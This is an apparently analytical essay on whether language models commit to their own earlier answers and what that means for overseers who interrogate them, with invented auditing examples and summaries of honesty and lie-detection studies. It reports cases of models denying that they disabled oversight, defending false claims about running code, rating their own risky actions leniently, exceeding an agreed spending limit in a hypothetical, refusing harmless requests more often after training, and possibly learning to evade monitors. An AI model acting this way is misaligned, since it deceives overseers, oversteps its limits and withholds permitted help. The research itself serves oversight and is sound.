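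A model can also reasonably treat its own promises differently from other people's. A colleague's promise to ask before placing large orders doesn't commit the model to anything. Placement should therefore matter for a promise, but origin perhaps should not, since a buyer will rely on a prefilled promise just as much as on one the model generated. Experiments on self-commitment should test promises and factual claims separately, because a placement effect that would be a bias for factual claims could be good conduct for promises.

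Sticking to a recommendation can also make a model look more reliable than it is. Hedden describes Fickle Frank, a physicist who changes his favourite interpretation of quantum mechanics several times a day without learning anything new. On Hedden's account, Frank's fault is that he holds unjustified beliefs, not that he is disloyal to his earlier self. His evidence supports the same beliefs all day, so the ones he moves between can't all be justified.

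A model that picks Aldern in 55 per cent of draws has a similar problem. If it then defends whichever supplier it picked, each buyer will get consistent advice, but 45 per cent of buyers with identical files will be advised to choose Brook.

### Explanations that predict and explanations that steer

Consistency within one conversation is different from consistency across conversations. Suppose the model tells a buyer that it ranks delivery record above price. This statement might predict what the model does in other conversations, where the statement isn't in context. It might also influence the model's next choice in this conversation because it is in context, and either could be true without the other.

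*Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to train the predictive kind. The researchers ask a model in one context how it handles a type of request, and give it such a request in another. Neither context includes the output from the other, so the model can't become consistent by reading its explanation and following it. A scoring procedure rates how well the explanation predicts the behaviour, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The training can change the explanations to fit the behaviour, the behaviour to fit the explanations, or both.

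In the researchers' first experiment, a model learned to produce flips of 100 imaginary coins, each with its own bias. For 50 coins, they also taught it to state the bias. For another 40, they rewarded it for stating a bias that fitted its own separately generated flips. They kept the last 10 for testing. On those coins, R², which would be 1 if the stated biases matched the flips perfectly, rose from 0.24 to 0.64. A model that had learned the true biases of all 90 training coins directly did about as well, at 0.62.

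In the second experiment, the researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write rules for when it would refuse requests. Gemini 2.5 Flash then tried to predict Llama's refusals on 400 borderline requests, with and without the rules. Before training, the rules made Gemini's predictions slightly worse. After the researchers trained the explanations, the rules eliminated 81 per cent of the errors Gemini made without them. Gemini also wrote new requests that Llama should refuse under its own rules. Llama refused 36 per cent of these before training and 92 per cent afterwards.

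Training the behaviour instead reduced the model's failure rate on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, from 15.0 to 0.5 per cent. The share of harmless requests that the model refused rose from 1 to 10 per cent, although Pres and colleagues describe this increase as small. The training did not make the rules more useful for predicting the model's behaviour.

Choosing between these two kinds of training is partly a matter of whether to treat the model's rule as a claim to correct or a promise to keep. Changing the model's behaviour to follow the rule makes sense if the rule is good, but if the rule misdescribes sensible behaviour, the rule should change. The consistency score can't show which should change, because a bad policy can be perfectly predictable. It can also be high for a rule with little content. The researchers found that without safeguards, models often drifted towards the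 rule "be safe", which is hard to violate but predicts very little.

In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) tested whether the explanations a model is trained to give stay accurate when its behaviour changes. In one task, they gave Qwen3-8B an exam question with a suggested answer and asked how its answer would change without the suggestion. They could check the reply by removing the suggestion and asking the question again. Without training to explain itself, and with only a few examples in the prompt, the model described its behaviour correctly in 14 to 18 per cent of cases across three tasks.

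The researchers then trained the model on correct explanations of its original behaviour, with a penalty for changing that behaviour. Some of the behaviour changed anyway, which left some of the training explanations out of date. In those cases, the model's explanations matched its current behaviour 79 per cent of the time in the exam task, 82 per cent in a task on moral judgements and 63 per cent in a task on refusals. The model had therefore learned to do more than repeat the explanations it was trained on.

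This result depends on the training conditions. Without the penalty, the explanations fitted the old behaviour better than the new. In another test on the exam task, the effect appeared only when at least about 70 per cent of the training explanations matched the model's current behaviour. Guo and colleagues trained each model on a single narrow task, so a model that can predict its response to a hint may still be unable to describe how it weighs delivery against price.

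Neither study tested whether a visible explanation affects the model's next choice. Researchers could test this by giving a model new supplier files with and without its stated rule in context. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model follows the rule in 60 per cent of cases without it in context and 90 per cent with it. The rule would then be a poor guide to what the model does when the rule isn't in context, even though the buyer usually sees it followed. To find out how much of the 30-point difference is due to the model having written the rule itself, the researchers would also have to present the same rule as a colleague's.

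## What this means for overseers who question a model

Suppose the manufacturer now lets the model place orders itself, and the model has promised to ask before spending more than £10,000. An auditor finds a £12,000 order that nobody approved and asks the model, in the same conversation, why it didn't ask first. The model replies that the limit applies only to new suppliers. That reply stays in the context, so it could influence the model's answer to the auditor's next question, and perhaps its next order.

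Interrogation-based oversight means asking a model about its actions or reasons and using the answers to judge it. It appeals to overseers because the record of a long task can take hours to read, and may show what the model did without showing why. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) say in *Spilling the Beans* that the main weakness is that models can lie. Self-commitment is a separate worry, because it could distort the answers of a model that has nothing to hide.

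### What an answer can do besides inform

When overseers question a model, it may defend what it has already written. In an example from *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), Qwen3.6-27B falsely claimed to have run some code and stood by the claim when the user asked about it. Li and colleagues cite an earlier finding that o1 mostly denied its malicious actions, such as disabling oversight, when researchers questioned it afterwards. Models can therefore maintain false accounts under questioning, but a model might repeat a false claim for reasons unrelated to having made it before. Khullar and colleagues provide more direct evidence of self-commitment. Models in their tests rated some risky actions more leniently when the actions appeared as their own. The models gave ratings, not explanations, so the idea that they also explain such actions more favourably is an inference.

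A model's earlier answers may also influence its later ones. Armstrong showed directly that inserting a Yes or No answer to one question shifts the model's answer to a different question, though often in the opposite direction. Li and colleagues noticed an effect of question order in actual interrogations. They gave GPT-4.1 an ordinary task and an objective to keep secret, such as booking only American Airlines flights even when others were far cheaper. After training the model to admit mistakes, they began each interrogation with a multiple-choice question, followed by three open-ended ones. When they dropped the multiple-choice question and asked more openly about the secret objective, the model more often denied having one or refused to answer.

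The researchers think an honest first answer helps the model "double down" on honesty. But it may also just be easier to make an admission by picking from a list. When they planted an admission as the untrained model's first answer, its later answers still revealed none of the details. So there is direct evidence that earlier answers can affect later ones, but not that this happens because the model wrote them itself.

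Finally, answering a question may change what the model does next. After telling an auditor that the limit applies only to new suppliers, the model might send a £15,000 order to an old supplier without asking. The auditor's question would then have helped cause more of the conduct under investigation. This is an inference, because none of the experiments described so far questions a model about its conduct and then measures its next action. They do show that models often keep a visible answer when asked again, and that their ratings shift after an essay.

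A simple test would be to copy the conversation up to the auditor's question, ask about the £12,000 order in one copy and about something unrelated in another, and then give both copies the same new order to place. A third copy, in which the auditor's message presents the explanation as a colleague's, would separate self-commitment from the exposure effect.

### Why three answers may be worth only one

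Suppose the auditor asks whether the model knew about the limit, whether it meant to avoid approval, and whether it has broken the limit elsewhere. All three answers suggest an honest mistake. Each is three times as likely if the mistake was honest as if the model evaded the limit deliberately.

If the answers are independent once we know whether the model is innocent, the auditor can multiply the ratios:

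3 × 3 × 3 = 27

Starting from even odds, the probability of innocence rises to 27/28, or 96 per cent. But suppose the last two answers merely follow the first. They would then be the same whether the model was innocent or guilty, so each contributes a factor of 1:

3 × 1 × 1 = 3

The probability is now only 75 per cent, although the auditor has read exactly the same three answers. The correct factor for a later answer takes the earlier one into account:

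factor = P(answer 2 | answer 1, innocent) / P(answer 2 | answer 1, guilty)

A case between these two is probably more realistic. Suppose an innocent model gives a favourable answer 90 per cent of the time and a guilty one 30 per cent, again a ratio of 3 to 1, and each later answer has a 50 per cent chance of copying the first and is otherwise independent of it. After a favourable first answer, an innocent model gives another with probability 0.95 and a guilty one with probability 0.65. Each later favourable answer therefore multiplies the odds that the model is innocent by only about 1.46.

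| How the later answers arise | Odds of innocence after three favourable answers | Probability of innocence | Chance that a guilty model contradicts a favourable first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 27 to 1 | 96% | 91% |
| Half of them copy the first | 6.4 to 1 | 87% | 58% |
| All of them copy the first | 3 to 1 | 75% | 0% |

Asking each question in a separate copy of the conversation prevents the model from copying its earlier answers, but the answers may still not be independent, because every copy contains the same transcript. For example, if the model wrote a note during the task that a limit didn't apply, its answers in all the copies may rely on that note.

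Li and colleagues ran each interrogation ten times per transcript and counted a detail as found if it came up in at least half of the runs. This averages out random variation between runs, but not an error that all ten share. Before its extra training, GPT-4.1 never admitted to having a secret objective, so ten denials gave no more evidence than one. A model without a secret objective would presumably deny having one too, so even the first denial would be no evidence. The auditor therefore needs to measure the 3 to 1 ratio on cases where the truth is known, rather than assume it.

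### Training a model to admit things

For the extra training, Li and colleagues used only 770 short conversations. In each one, the model answered a factual question correctly or incorrectly, the user asked whether the answer was true, and the model replied honestly. None of the conversations involved secret objectives.

After this training, the model admitted its secret objectives when questioned, and the F1 score for detecting them rose from 0 to 0.98. It hardly ever confessed to an objective it didn't have. Across the four tasks, the interrogations recovered 28 to 100 per cent of the objective's details, compared with none before training.

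The questions came at the end of the task conversation, so the model saw its earlier conduct as its own. It still admitted the objective, though its training may have made this easier. In half of the training examples, the model declared its own previous answer false, which is close to practice in not defending what it has already written. Training another copy to correct only the user's mistakes would show whether this mattered.

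The researchers also learned less about the model's conduct from an admission than one might expect. The model's answers described its instructions whether or not it had carried them out, and it completed the secret objectives at much the same rate as before. An auditor still has to check the model's actions, such as any orders it sent, to know whether it followed those instructions.

In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), Joglekar, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to follow its answer, on request, with a confession reporting whether it had followed its instructions. The reward for the confession depends only on its honesty and doesn't affect the reward for the answer, which removes one incentive to defend a bad answer. However, the model still confesses as the assistant, with the answer in context, so it treats that answer as its own. *Training Language Models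 for Introspective Oversight* points out that a model can also sincerely misdescribe its actions. Training for honesty can't correct such errors when the model lacks the information to describe its actions accurately.

### Asking a simulated criminal about its log

In *VirtualCrime*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had eight models from 2025 plan crimes such as theft and kidnapping in a text simulation. After a run, they gave the model a log of its actions and asked three multiple-choice questions in a single request: whether the log showed the model taking three listed actions, who had decided on those actions, and whether a claim about the log was credible.

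The log was the same in every condition, but the accompanying claims varied. Some versions included the claim that a user had carried out the model's plans in the real world, and some added that investigators had evidence of this. In others, the claim was that responsibility would depend on whether the user or the model had worked out the details.

Six of the models confirmed the listed actions in 88 to 100 per cent of runs, whatever claims the prompt included. Claude Sonnet 4.5 confirmed them in 87.5 per cent of runs without an added claim, but in 6.2 per cent when the prompt included the evidence and the statement about responsibility. Its refusals, which include replies in an unusable format, rose from 4.5 to 73.2 per cent. Its conduct was identical in both cases, so an overseer who read the refusals as a sign of guilt would have been misled by the wording of their own question.

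The models probably did not see the log as their own, because each call was independent of the simulation and the questions and claims referred to "the model" in the third person. In runs without an added claim, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to answer about its own logs 91.8 per cent of the time, about Sonnet's logs 90.6 per cent of the time, and about the other six models' logs 83.0 per cent of the time. It seems to have been avoiding the subject more than protecting itself, although refusal rates this high leave little room for a difference.

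Tang and colleagues conclude that a model's statements after the event can't reliably verify its behaviour. The refusals support this, because both Claude models refused often under the stronger claims, even though one had used excessive force or destruction in 18.3 per cent of its simulated crimes and the other in 5.0 per cent. The confirmations are weaker evidence either way, since a model could answer the first question correctly just by reading the log. The correct answer to the question about who decided is also debatable, because the researchers counted "decided autonomously by the model" as matching the log, but their own prompts had assigned the crime and told the model to propose harmful actions.

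### An observer that shares the assistant's network

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* adds an observer role to the conversation, alongside the user and the assistant. The observer is the same neural network as the assistant, but it answers under its own label and describes "the assistant" in the third person. An overseer can query it after the user's message to ask what the assistant will do, or after a reply to ask what the assistant did. The software keeps the observer's answers out of the assistant's context, so they can't affect what the assistant does next.

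The researchers built their observer on Qwen3.6-27B and trained it on about 50,000 examples. In half of them, the observer predicted features of a reply from the user's message alone. For the other half, the researchers gave the assistant a hidden instruction, such as to adopt a persona, then removed the instruction and trained the observer to answer questions about the reply. They then used reinforcement learning to reward accurate predictions, including predictions of how the assistant's behaviour would change if someone edited the prompt. Throughout, they mixed in training that moved the assistant back towards its original behaviour.

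They then compared methods on five kinds of misconduct or bias, including changing a moral verdict to suit the user, lying in response to a question with a harmful purpose, claiming to be human, and cheating on a coding task. The table gives the average AUROC, which Khullar and colleagues also used for ratings of patches.

| Who answers the overseer's question | How the assistant's replies appear to it | Average AUROC |
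|---|---|---|
| The trained observer | As the assistant's turns, in their original place | 0.907 |
| The assistant after similar training | As its own turns | 0.877 |
| The assistant after general honesty training | As its own turns | 0.864 |
| GLM-5.3, a much larger model | As a transcript of another model | 0.828 |
| A decoder that reads the assistant's internal states | Only through those states | 0.796 |
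| The untrained assistant in a fresh context | As text in a user message | 0.793 |
| The untrained assistant, asked a follow-up question | As its own turns | 0.776 |

The researchers thought that an assistant might be more honest when reviewing its transcript in a fresh context, because it wouldn't have to stay consistent with its earlier replies. But the average score was only slightly higher with a fresh context (0.793) than with a follow-up question (0.776). On 400 cases of possible sycophancy, the follow-up question did much better, scoring 0.754 against 0.608 for the fresh context. The fresh context presumably helped on some of the other tests, since the overall averages are so close.

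The observer led the similarly trained assistant by 0.03, as one would expect if speaking as the assistant made a model defend its replies. But the two training runs also differed in other ways, so self-commitment may not explain the whole gap.

In one test, models estimated odd quantities, such as the number of black spots on all the world's giraffes. Some prompts included a note that a high estimate would lead to a donation to a bad cause. Models were worse at recognising that such a note had biased an existing answer than at predicting that it would bias a future one. The researchers describe this as reluctance to acknowledge bias in one's own previous answers. Another possible explanation, equally consistent with the result, is that it is harder to work out what an answer would have been than to predict what it will be.

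The observer's advantage also depends on how the researchers scored it. The figures in the table come from the probabilities of the possible answers, without any reasoning. When the observer and GLM-5.3 reasoned first and then stated a percentage, they scored 0.823 and 0.822. The experiment covered only one assistant, and the coding test had only 40 cases.

Training the observer unexpectedly improved ordinary follow-up questions to the assistant, from 0.776 to 0.892, even though the assistant still saw its replies as its own. This suggests that much of the questions' earlier weakness had other causes, although the researchers couldn't tell whether the assistant had become better at describing itself or its behaviour had become easier to detect. They advise against using the observer's reports to train the assistant, because it might learn to evade the observer.

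### Copies, question order and fresh contexts

Overseers who can't train an observer can still change how they ask. The available methods address different problems:

| Method | Does the model still see its conduct as its own? | Can later answers follow earlier ones? | Can the answers affect the model's next action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question a copy of the conversation, then discard it | Yes | Yes | No |
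| Use a new copy for each question | Yes | No | No |
| Vary the order of the questions | Yes | Yes, but the auditor may notice | Yes, unless the auditor uses copies |
| Review the transcript in a fresh context | No, unless the prompt says so | Yes, unless each question has its own context | No |

Questioning a copy of the conversation keeps the question and answer out of the original. If the copy uses the same model and includes any hidden reasoning, it also starts from the same state. But a model that can place orders could place a real one from inside the copy, so the auditor has to disable its tools or duplicate the systems they act on. Without tools, the model can't look anything up to check its answer. Discarding the copy also discards anything useful the model said there, such as a promise to ask next time, so the auditor would have to instruct the model again in the original.

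Putting each question to a separate copy of the model normally takes no more input than asking them all in a row, because each request includes the whole conversation anyway. The main drawback is that the auditor can't press the model on what it has just said. A follow-up such as "Which suppliers count as new?" makes sense only in a copy that contains the first answer. The auditor can let that conversation continue, but should then count everything in it as closer to one piece of evidence than to several. With separate copies, the auditor also can't lead up to a question with an easier one, which seemed to help Li and colleagues obtain fuller admissions.

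Copies are especially useful for questions about reasons. In Shkolnikov's cases of deferred commitment, asking again in the same conversation would produce the reason the model happened to write first. If the auditor instead asks ten copies why the model placed the £12,000 order, and six replies cite the exemption for old suppliers while four cite an overlooked limit, the auditor knows that the first reply was partly chance. Ten identical replies would suggest that the transcript makes the model very likely to give that explanation, but not that the explanation is true.

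Varying the order of the questions can show whether the answers depend on one another, but it can't make them independent. Three questions have 6 possible orders and six have 720, so the auditor would normally try a random selection. Each order has to start from the conversation as it was before any of the questions, so this method needs copies too. If the model admits knowing about the limit only when asked about it first, the auditor has important evidence that earlier questions or answers affect the admission. If its answers never change, they might be independent, or the transcript might be determining all of them.

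Of these methods, only reviewing the transcript in a fresh context removes the label marking the conduct as the model's own. However, the model then has no access to the state that produced the conduct. It reads the same events in a different format, usually without the hidden reasoning, and infers from scratch what "the assistant" was doing.

Moving a conversation into a user message can make an assistant less accurate about what it would say next. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* reports a test of 489 multiple-choice questions about replies that the assistant hadn't written yet. The assistant answered 58 per cent correctly when asked within the conversation and 50 per cent when the conversation was pasted into a user message. For questions about which specific example or value the reply would name, accuracy fell from 62 to 39 per cent. The assistant had no earlier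 reply to defend on this test, so moving the conversation reduced accuracy without any offsetting benefit.

A fresh review can still be worthwhile. In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested models that make statements they appear to believe are false. According to a summary, *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*, these models could often identify their own lies when the researchers asked separately, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.88. However, in *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving found that many models trained to lie don't verifiably believe the opposite of what they say, so a high score on such a model may not mean that it has recognised a lie.

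The reviewer can also be a different model, which has no earlier conduct to defend. Training a model specially for this may not be worth the effort. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) found in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* that trained detectors barely beat ordinary prompted models on unfamiliar kinds of lies, and that larger prompted models often did better. However, a different model can't report anything about the act that the transcript doesn't reveal.

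### Whether a recorded commitment helps the overseer

Someone might reply that auditors should want a model to commit to an account. A person who gives a statement to an investigator can't easily change the story later, and any change is revealing. If the model writes that the buyer approved the £12,000 order by phone, the auditor has a definite claim to check. On this view, an auditor who discards the conversation loses a statement that could expose a false account.

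The argument is correct that a record is valuable, but the auditor can keep one without showing it to the model. Leaving the first answer in context may reduce the chance that the model contradicts it. In the invented example, a guilty model whose first answer was favourable has a 91 per cent chance of contradicting it in the next two answers if all the answers are independent. If half of the later answers copy the first, the chance is only 58 per cent. Copying makes contradictions less frequent, but each one is equally strong evidence, because a contradiction can occur only when an answer doesn't copy the first.

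Comparing answers from separate copies is therefore a better way to find contradictions, but it will also find harmless ones. An innocent model's answers vary because they are sampled randomly. In the same example, there is a 19 per cent chance that at least one of its next two answers will contradict a favourable first answer. So the auditor needs to know how often the model contradicts itself about orders that were properly approved.

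Contradictions with outside records are less affected by this problem. Whether a phone log lists a call from the buyer doesn't depend on how consistently the model describes the call. A model that sticks to its account can help here, because further questions will produce more details to check, such as the time of the call. The auditor can ask for those details in one continuing copy of the model and give the account's consistency very little weight as evidence.

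Auditors may also have reason to leave some answers in the original conversation. If the model admits that it should have asked and promises to ask in future, leaving the promise there may make it more likely to ask. The auditor would then be using the answer to change the model's behaviour, so good behaviour afterwards would be weak evidence of how the model behaves in conversations without the promise.
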